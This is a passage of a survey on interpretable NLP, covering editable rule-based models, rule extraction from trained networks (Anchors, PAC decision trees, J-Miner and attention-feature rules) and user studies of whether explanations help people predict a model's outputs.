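Length is another obstacle. Evans and Grefenstette admit that large learned programs become less readable, especially when they include predicates the system invented, though they still consider them easier to understand than a large table of numbers. Ordering the rules also makes them harder to follow. In an "if, else if" list, the tenth rule applies only when the first nine don't, so a reader has to keep all ten in mind. Decision sets avoid this because each rule states its own conditions in full.

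A short set of rules can also be simpler than it looks. RLIE ended with three rules for predicting which headline attracts more readers, with weights of 0.039, 0.005 and 0. The weights show that the first rule, about surprising outcomes, determines nearly every prediction to which it applies.

### Changing a rule

The best reason to accept some loss of accuracy is that people can correct the model directly. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would need new training data or cleaned texts to stop doing so. In a rule-based classifier, the same fault would appear as a rule that mentions "Posting", and someone could delete it. Similarly, a developer who found a word-overlap rule in an NLI system could remove it.

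There is still little evidence that editing the rules helps, because the HEIDL study did not separate the benefit of editing rules from the benefit of choosing them.

Zhou and colleagues write that people can edit one standalone rule without checking the others again. This is true of what each rule means, but not of how an edit affects the whole system. Deleting a bad rule changes nothing for texts that another rule also covers, which is why HEIDL shows what a rule adds to the rules already accepted. In RLIE, a reworded rule needs new judgements on the training texts, and the whole set of rules needs new weights. In Zhou and colleagues' final system, editing the rulebook has no effect until someone retrains the small model.

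## How can rules be extracted from a trained network?

Most networks in use were not built from rules, and replacing them with rule-based models would often reduce accuracy. Researchers can instead keep the network and extract rules that describe its behaviour. Some methods send the network inputs and look only at its outputs, as LIME does. Others read the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. Either way, the rules are a kind of surrogate, so researchers have to measure their fidelity.

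### A rule for one prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's linear model with a rule. An anchor is a condition that is true of the input and almost always leads to the same prediction, whatever else the input contains. For text, the condition is that certain words are present. To test a condition, the method keeps those words and randomly replaces others with similar words of the same grammatical type, so the results still read like sentences.

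Two numbers describe a rule $A$ for an input $x$:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\big[\mathbf 1[f(z)=f(x)]\big],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}[A(z)]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of variants, $D(\cdot\mid A)$ is $D$ restricted to variants that satisfy the rule, and $A(z)$ is 1 if variant $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 if not. Precision is the share of rule-satisfying variants that get the original prediction. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the rule. In the paper's experiments, an anchor needs a precision of at least 0.95, and the method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage.

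The earlier classifier gave "not bad" a probability of 0.8 for "positive", but only 0.1 for "bad" and 0.4 for "not". If the variants drop each word half the time, the rule that "bad" is present holds for two of the four variants. Only one of those two is positive, so the rule's precision is 50%. The rule for "not" also has a precision of 50%. Requiring both words raises precision to 100% and lowers coverage from 50% to 25%. This joint rule includes the interaction between the two words, which LIME's linear model left out.

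A rule that lists every word of a text is always an anchor, so this result is trivial for a two-word review. It is more informative for "This movie is not bad.", where Ribeiro and colleagues found the same anchor, "not" and "bad", for a neural sentiment classifier. If those two words stay, the others can change and the prediction will nearly always remain positive. For a sentence containing "not good", the anchor was "not" and "good", and the prediction was negative. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first sentence, which would mislead anyone who applied that weight to the second.

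A text with 20 different words has over a million possible rules of this kind, so the method builds them up gradually:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every variant satisfies.
2. It makes a set of longer rules by adding one word at a time.
3. It runs the model on random variants to estimate the precision of each candidate, drawing more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart.
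4. It keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends them again.
5. Among the rules that very probably reach the required precision, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

This took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation.

A short anchor can expose a fault. Shown a photograph of a dog, one system correctly answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" But the anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured.

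Rules with high precision often have low coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen rows of three datasets with features such as age and occupation. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, depending on the dataset and model, but the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the rows. Coverage is worst for predictions close to the model's decision boundary. For a person whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age range, race and occupation. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful for these predictions.

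Precision also depends on which variants the method generates. Replacing words in place never swaps the manager and the secretary, so a precise anchor for that pair would not show whether the model's prediction depends on who encouraged whom.

### A tree for many inputs

A decision tree makes a prediction for every input, so it can describe the whole network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced an early method, TREPAN, that grows a tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree learner can run short of training examples deep in the tree, because each question divides them. TREPAN can generate new inputs that reach that part of the tree and use the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees were comprehensible and had high fidelity to the network.

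High fidelity on a sample may still be luck. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many queries are enough to rule out luck with a chosen probability. It tests four BERT and RoBERTa models, which fill in a missing word, on sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The decision tree predicts whether the model rates "she" or "he" as more likely, given one of five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations.

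Suppose the tree gets at most $k$ of $m$ sampled sentences wrong. Its error on sentences drawn the same way is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $m\ge k/\epsilon$ and

$$m\ge\frac1\epsilon\left[\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|\,(k+1)\,\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}+k\right]+k$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of trees the method could have chosen. More candidate trees require more queries, because one of them is more likely to fit the sample by chance. For trees with three questions, Ozaki and colleagues set this number at $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion. With $k=10$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula requires 277 sentences and guarantees a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% probability.

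The trees relied mostly on occupation. Half of their most common rules predicted "she" for nurses, while others predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers. These rules agree with an earlier study of the same models, and the trees make the bias easy to see.

The guarantee adds little in this experiment, though, because the template produces only 360 sentences and the sample sizes ranged from 124 to 546. Querying all 360 would have given the exact fidelity. A guarantee is more useful when there are too many inputs to try, but it covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A tree for this template may therefore not describe how the models write about nurses elsewhere. The template also supplied 22 ready-made yes/no features, which ordinary text does not.

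### Turning neurons into conditions

The conditions in a rule can also come from the network's internal states. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) turns individual neurons into yes/no tests. For each class, the method looks for neurons that are more active on texts of that class, and picks the threshold that best separates those texts from the rest. If a neuron's activation is above the threshold for 90% of sad tweets and below it for 80% of other tweets, the neuron scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 out of a possible 2. The method then learns rules that combine the tests from the highest-scoring neurons with "and", "or" and "not".

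Geng and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, with tweets labelled as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules based on the first layer classified 38.9% of tweets correctly, and rules based on the last layer 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the network. The last-layer rules' fidelity to the network could still be much lower, because the rules and the network are each wrong on about 19% of tweets, and if these were different tweets, the two would disagree on about 39%.

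A rule such as "neuron 12 and neuron 305 are active" also needs translating into words. Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and recorded which ones made a rule stop firing. For the main sadness rule in the last layer, these included "sad", "lost" and "depression". In the first layer, they were mostly words like "the" and "of". A classifier based on the last layer's words reached an F1 of only 0.499 on sadness. This was better than a standard emotion dictionary's 0.297, but it suggests that much of what the neurons detect was lost when the rules were translated into words.

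### J-Miner

In August 2026, Gao, Huang and colleagues introduced *J-Miner*, a method that extracts rules with named conditions. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters as a separate classifier for each task. J-Miner then extracts rules from each classifier in four steps.

First, it translates internal states into words. A language model ends with a step that turns its final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. J-Miner applies this step to vectors from earlier layers, after multiplying them by a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer usually affects the final one:

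$$r_{\ell,p}=U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,p})$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $p$, $J_\ell$ is the matrix for that layer, $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the result, and $U$ turns it into word scores. J-Miner keeps the top three words for each token in roughly the last two fifths of the layers. A variable such as "worse" is on if "worse" is among these words, whether or not the text contains it. The method excludes names that give away the label, such as "positive" in sentiment analysis.

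Second, J-Miner ranks the variables by the difference in how often they are on in the classifier's two predicted classes. If "bad" is on for 60% of the texts that the classifier calls negative and 10% of those it calls positive, the gap is 50 points. A rule using this variable alone would agree with the classifier on 75% of texts, averaged over the two classes.

Third, it keeps the top variables, usually 16. Fourth, it fits a rule to the classifier's decisions instead of the correct labels. The rule can be a Boolean expression with up to five conditions, or a scorecard that adds a weight for every active variable and predicts one class if the total is above zero.

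For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active variables included "bad", "worse" and "amazing". J-Miner read "amazing" from the vector at "soooo". The scorecard's negative weights for "bad" and "worse" outweighed its positive weight for "amazing". The Boolean rule allowed a positive verdict only if "bad" and "worse" were off, so both rules matched the classifier's negative prediction.

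The table shows how often scorecards agreed with the classifier on new texts. The scorecards in the last column use 16 words from the text itself, chosen and weighted in the same way.

| Task | One variable | 16 variables | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
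| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

Always guessing the most common label would give 50% to 57%. The Boolean rules, which are easier to read, had an average fidelity of about 86%. Results were similar for larger Qwen models and for Gemma, Llama and Phi models on four of the tasks.

The variables mostly respond to something other than the words they are named after. In only 9.8% of cases where a variable was on did the text contain its named word. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards without the cases where the word appeared, average fidelity was still 88.6%. It fell to 63.3% when they used only those cases.

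This explains the advantage over literal words, but it also makes the conditions as opaque as the questions that a language model answers in a decision tree. The classifier has already done much of its computation by the time J-Miner reads a variable, so "hate" in a toxicity rule may mean nearly the same thing as the verdict "toxic". However, rules that used only the earliest of these layers still reached 83% to 89% on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. At that depth, the label read directly from the classifier's answer position matched the final prediction only 55% to 60% of the time. The variables therefore carry useful information before the answer appears at that position, although the tokens of the text could already carry a partial verdict.

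### Why the classifier's errors are a hard test

Two accurate models agree on most texts because both are right. If a classifier and a rule each label 95% of texts correctly in a two-label task, they must agree on at least 90%, even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing them only on the texts the classifier gets wrong removes this source of agreement, since a rule that always gave the correct label would match the classifier on none of those texts.

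The classifiers made 281 errors on the six test sets. J-Miner's scorecards made the same wrong prediction in 186 cases, or 66.2%, compared with 50.9% for literal words. The rules therefore capture some of the classifiers' peculiarities, but they fail to reproduce a third of the errors, which are often the cases where people most want an explanation.

As a control, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions. This version still reproduced 63.7% of the errors, compared with 66.2%, a difference of only seven errors. Most of the match therefore comes from the choice of variables and the internal states they read, and fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions adds little. Some errors may also come from texts that mislead almost any classifier, since even the literal words reproduced half of them.

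### Agreement and mechanism

A rule can agree with a network on every test example without describing how the network works. A word-overlap rule would agree with an error-free model on about 89% of the MNLI examples where the rule applies, and distinguishing the two would require examples like those in HANS.

Gao and colleagues also showed that a system can get better at imitating a classifier's decisions while describing its internal states less accurately. They trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict J-Miner's 16 variables from the text, then applied the original scorecard to its predictions. The network got all 16 variables right on only 18.4% of texts, yet the scorecard's verdicts agreed with the classifier's 91.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the scorecard used the classifier's real internal states. When they also trained the network to match the classifier's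 verdicts, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became slightly worse.

Researchers can get evidence about the mechanism by changing something, such as the input, and checking whether the rule predicts the effect. Gao and colleagues took the active variable that contributed most to each scorecard's decision, deleted the words where J-Miner had detected it, and predicted which way the classifier's score would move. In one toxic comment, J-Miner had detected the variable "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words changed the classifier's label to non-toxic, while deleting two random words, "won" and "best", did not.

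Over the six tasks, the prediction was right for about 61% of the texts Gao and colleagues could test, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of words at random. The difference was clear on every task, so the rules help locate words that matter to the classifier. But 61% is not high for a question with two likely answers, and on film reviews the prediction was right only 51% of the time. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" also switched off three variables besides "hate". The researchers acknowledge that such a test can't isolate the effect of a single variable.

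Changing the network's internal states directly is more precise. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) switch off a neuron by replacing its activation with an average value, then see which answers change. They test neurons in groups to save time and narrow the search to the influential ones. For each influential neuron, they learn a rule that predicts when switching it off will change the answer. In arithmetic, a rule might refer to whether the first number is divisible by 3 or the result lies between 175 and 200.

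Switching off all the influential neurons together made at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers wrong. This alone is weak evidence for the rules, because damaging enough of a network will ruin its arithmetic. The same kind of intervention also corrected up to 72.8% of wrong answers, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons across all the tasks they tried, but only 399 had a rule whose predictions correlated at 0.70 or more with the real effects on new inputs. Many neurons therefore affect the answers, but there is no simple description of when they do.

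### Rules from attention weights

Rules can also come from the network's own parameters, so that they describe part of its calculation. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Researchers can break down its output, a long vector, into features, which are patterns that are each active in only some texts. They usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

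The formula for attention suggests a more direct approach. Ignoring some details, a feature's activation at token $t$ is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i\Big),\qquad \sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}=1$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $i$, and $v_i$ measures how strongly token $i$ promotes the feature, or suppresses it if negative. The attention weights always add up to one, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from the others. This produces three kinds of rules:

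- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one token follows another at any distance, as in "If … then".
- **Absence rules** suppress the feature when a particular token is present.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often tokens occur.

Suppose a feature promotes "English" as the next word after "speaks". Friedman and colleagues illustrate the rules with Canadian cities. "Vancouver … speaks" should activate the feature, but "Montreal … speaks" should not. Let "Vancouver" have a value of 1, "Montreal" −0.5 and all other words 0. Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, each "Vancouver" gets a weight of 6, "Montreal" gets 12 and the other words get 2 in total.

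| Cities before "speaks" | Attention to Vancouver | Attention to Montreal | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Vancouver three times, Montreal | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Adding "Montreal" switches the feature off, both by drawing attention away from "Vancouver" and by counting against the feature. Two more mentions of "Vancouver" switch it back on, so when "Montreal" is present, the feature depends on how many times "Vancouver" appears.

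Absence rules are hard to discover from examples because the texts that activate a feature most don't contain the token that suppresses it. One feature in GPT-2 small is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Its top examples are addresses without "twitter", so they would suggest that it detects web addresses in general. Finding the exception would require looking for texts that should activate the feature and don't. There are far too many of those to read without knowing what to look for, but the weights show which tokens to try.

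To check the absence rules, Friedman and colleagues added the suppressing token to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The average activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies, up to four. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a token that could suppress the feature. The paper's estimates of how many features have an absence rule range from over a quarter to a majority.

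About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The test was fairly easy, though, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most from texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules also became longer and less accurate in later layers, where the inputs are features that need their own explanations rather than single tokens. They are based on the assumption that one pair of features determines the attention between two tokens, when many pairs may contribute. Each rule also describes only when one feature of one attention head is active, not what the model writes.

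## Which explanations help people predict or check a model?

An accurate rule about one attention head may not help a user predict what the model will do. Unlike faithfulness, usefulness depends on what a person can do with the explanation, so researchers have to test it on people. The usual measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on a new input. The prediction should match the model's output even when that output is wrong. If a sentiment classifier calls "not bad" negative, someone who understands the classifier should predict "negative".

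### Forward and counterfactual tests

In a forward simulation test, participants study some inputs and the model's outputs, then predict its outputs for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see one input with its output and predict what the model will do with an altered version. For example, they might see that a model answered "entailment" for a sentence pair about the manager and the secretary, then predict its answer after someone swaps the two nouns in the premise. An explanation that mentions only shared words suggests "entailment" again, while one that describes the passive suggests a change. Researchers compare how often participants predict correctly with and without explanations.

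Such tests can easily go wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed theirs to avoid four problems in earlier work:

- An explanation can give away the answer. LIME shows a predicted probability, for instance, so nobody should have to predict the same output that LIME is explaining.
- If the model is usually right, people can do well by giving the correct answer. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.
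- People may learn from the examples alone, so their accuracy without explanations has to be measured too.
- Letting people skip inputs favours narrow explanations such as anchors, so participants had to answer every time.

### Five explanations and 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In each test, a student predicted the outputs of one of two classifiers. One classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, the closest prototype with its most important words, a decision-boundary example, or all four combined. A decision-boundary example changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. Ten students took a second test on the other classifier, with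 a different kind of explanation.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of the model's original predictions. Half of the alterations left the model's prediction unchanged.

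The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed once students had explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same 2,166 responses in two ways. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
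| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on tabular data and prototypes in the counterfactual test gave statistically significant gains. No explanation gave a significant gain on text, where students started at 62.7%. But the intervals are too wide to show that the explanations were useless. LIME's true effect on text could range from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Each combination of data and explanation had only about four test sessions.

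The two significant results also deserve caution, because about one of the 20 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but students also had more practice by the second round, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice would probably inflate the gains, which makes the weak results on text more discouraging.

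One test item shows how an explanation can help. The classifier had labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and the altered version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which both remained, suggesting that the prediction would stay positive. With LIME or a prototype, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

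In another item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction changed to negative. The anchor for the original prediction was the word "bittersweet", so students couldn't tell from it what the model would predict without that word. The five words in LIME's explanation all had tiny weights. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

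Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.8, although it had barely improved their predictions. On text, each extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may have a small link to accuracy, but they can't replace testing what people learned from an explanation.

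### Editing a review to change the prediction

Predicting a model's output after seeing a few examples is hard, and people might learn something useful about the model even if they can't do it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a second task. Its 173 crowdworkers guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but couldn't invent rude staff. They saw the classifier's confidence change as they typed. They were shown explanations for 20 training reviews but not for 10 test reviews, and each test review came after two training reviews so that they had less to remember.

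Some groups worked with BERT and saw words highlighted by LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a global surrogate, a linear model fitted to BERT's predictions on 13,700 additional hotel reviews. The surrogate agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. One of the groups shown these highlights also got a list of the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each class. The table shows how the BERT groups did, with the editing results from the test reviews.

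| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in BERT's confidence | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but the word list clearly helped them edit reviews. The surrogate's weights alone seemed to help too, though on the test reviews this fell just short of statistical significance. LIME probably helped less because each of its explanations covers only one review, while a list of words also applies to later ones. People did follow LIME's highlights, since 67% of the first words they replaced were among the fifth it had highlighted most strongly. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits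 to words highlighted by the other methods.

The editing task favours word lists, because knowing a few words to add or delete is enough to do well. To predict the label, people must weigh all the cues in a review, and those with the list predicted no better than those without it.

Two other groups worked with a simple linear classifier instead of BERT. The group that saw the classifier's own weights, which are as faithful as an explanation can be, guessed right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the group without explanations. The weights therefore made no clear difference to people's accuracy.

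### Explanations shown next to the question

Xie and colleagues reported much higher scores in a user test of Proto-lm, their prototype network. Crowdworkers saw an input with an explanation and tried to predict the model's answer. The inputs came from the film review dataset SST-2 and from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
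| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient method) | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Closest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

These numbers can't be compared with Hase and Bansal's, because Xie and colleagues explained the same prediction that people had to guess. If the five closest prototypes are all favourable reviews, "positive" is an obvious guess. The models were about 95% to 97% accurate, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have beaten every score in the table. People can usually tell whether a film review is favourable, yet those given random prototypes did no better than chance, which suggests that they relied on the explanations rather than the reviews.

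The lead over LIME is also small, at about four answers on SST-2 with three workers and 50 examples per dataset. The test shows that people can read a label off a set of prototypes, but not that they could predict the model's output on an input without an explanation.

### What people prefer

Many user studies only measure which explanation people prefer. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (*How Can I Explain This to You?*, 2020) showed 455 crowdworkers pairs of explanations and asked them to choose the better one. When similar training examples were one of the options, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heart recordings and 70.9% for audio. For the sentiment of tweets, they chose LIME most often, at 70.4%.

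The reversal makes sense, because a single word can often determine the sentiment of a tweet. Similar tweets are harder to interpret. In one case, they included "Cooking with my stepfather" and "glee club party", which have little in common except a cheerful tone. The result is weak evidence about tasks such as natural language inference, where the answer depends less on single words.

People also seem to like explanations that use units larger than single words. In the evaluation of *CafGa*, the tool for grouping words, four experts compared users' groupings with those of two automatic methods and found the users' groupings most helpful in 64% of comparisons. This is weak evidence because there were so few judges.

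A larger study by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared highlighted words with written explanations of why a product review was fake. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, then put the cues they described, such as contradictions and excessive detail, into a language model's prompt. One of the model's explanations mentioned that a reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), ratings from 166 participants averaged +1.33 for satisfaction, +1.22 for trust and +0.83 for mental effort.

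The preference is strong, but the six qualities that participants rated are hardly six separate findings, since satisfaction and understandability, for instance, had a correlation of 0.99. More importantly, the prompt has the language model make its own judgment of the review and justify it with cues that people already believe in. The prompt doesn't include the words that the separate classifier relied on, so the written explanations and the highlights may describe different decisions.

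Those beliefs can also be wrong. One interviewee had thought fake reviews were long and polished, then learned they often weren't. In the hotel dataset that Arora and colleagues used, people can tell fake reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time. An explanation that matches people's intuitions could make a wrong verdict more convincing. Naveed and colleagues didn't measure whether their explanations were faithful or whether they helped anyone spot fakes.

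### Helping people reach the right answer

Checking a model's verdict means judging whether it is correct, which is different from predicting it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a test of this with hotel reviews. Crowdworkers labelled 20 reviews as genuine or fake, with different kinds of help. One group saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data. Because they always saw one of each, the labels alone didn't reveal the model's verdict, whereas Proto-lm's prototypes could.

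*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) used the same task to test explanations based on text patterns, which are close to rules. People judged ten reviews, studied a tutorial with explanations and were tested again, with and without explanations beside the reviews. The explanations left out the model's prediction. This design separates what people learned in the tutorial from the help they got by seeing explanations during the test.

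The choice of task can reverse a comparison between explanations. One study covered by the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found that people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but examples more than rules in proxy tasks (simplified substitutes such as guessing the system's output). Rules also took more mental effort in the proxy tasks. An explanation chosen by testing whether people can guess a model's output may therefore be the wrong one for someone who has to act on the model's advice.

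*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, describes a study outside language in which Cai and colleagues tested similar examples on 1,150 users of a drawing game. Users who saw the examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. But feeling that you understand a system is different from being able to predict it, as the students' ratings of LIME showed.

None of these studies tested citations or training examples ranked by influence, so their results don't show whether ContextCite or influence functions would help people.

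### Letting a model make the predictions

Human participants are expensive, so recent studies often have a language model predict another model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini receives a Wikipedia passage, a question, one model's answer and sometimes an explanation, then predicts that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some questions have no answer in the passage.

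The researchers turned importance scores into sentences, such as a statement of which part of the passage the model mainly relied on. They compared these with explanations the models wrote themselves. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +13.8 |
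| Most important sentence and words | +8.6 |
| Most important words | −0.3 |
| Important evidence, rewritten by a language model | +2.1 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | +21.5 |

Single words were useless here, while whole sentences helped a lot. Making the evidence more fluent removed most of the benefit.

Chains of thought helped most, but much of the information they added was about the passage rather than the particular model. One included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, from which GPT-5-mini could infer that a question about the latter had no answer. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama and by 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models, so only about six points of the gain seem specific to Llama.

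*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of itself helped a separate model predict its behavior. It found that self-explanations had an advantage over an outside observer's explanations, which fits the extra six points. But these gains were measured with a language model as the reader.

Explanations improved people's predictions far less in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), though they made people much more confident. In the study, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and predicted its answers to altered versions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

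In the same study, weaker language models gained about 31 points and stronger ones gained 15. Part of this may be because the models could apparently decline to predict, while people always had to guess. The models were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that people answered, the model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

The volunteers' comments suggest that a written explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, volunteers had to guess. Sometimes a convincing detail led a volunteer to change a correct prediction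 to a wrong one. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but the comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer.
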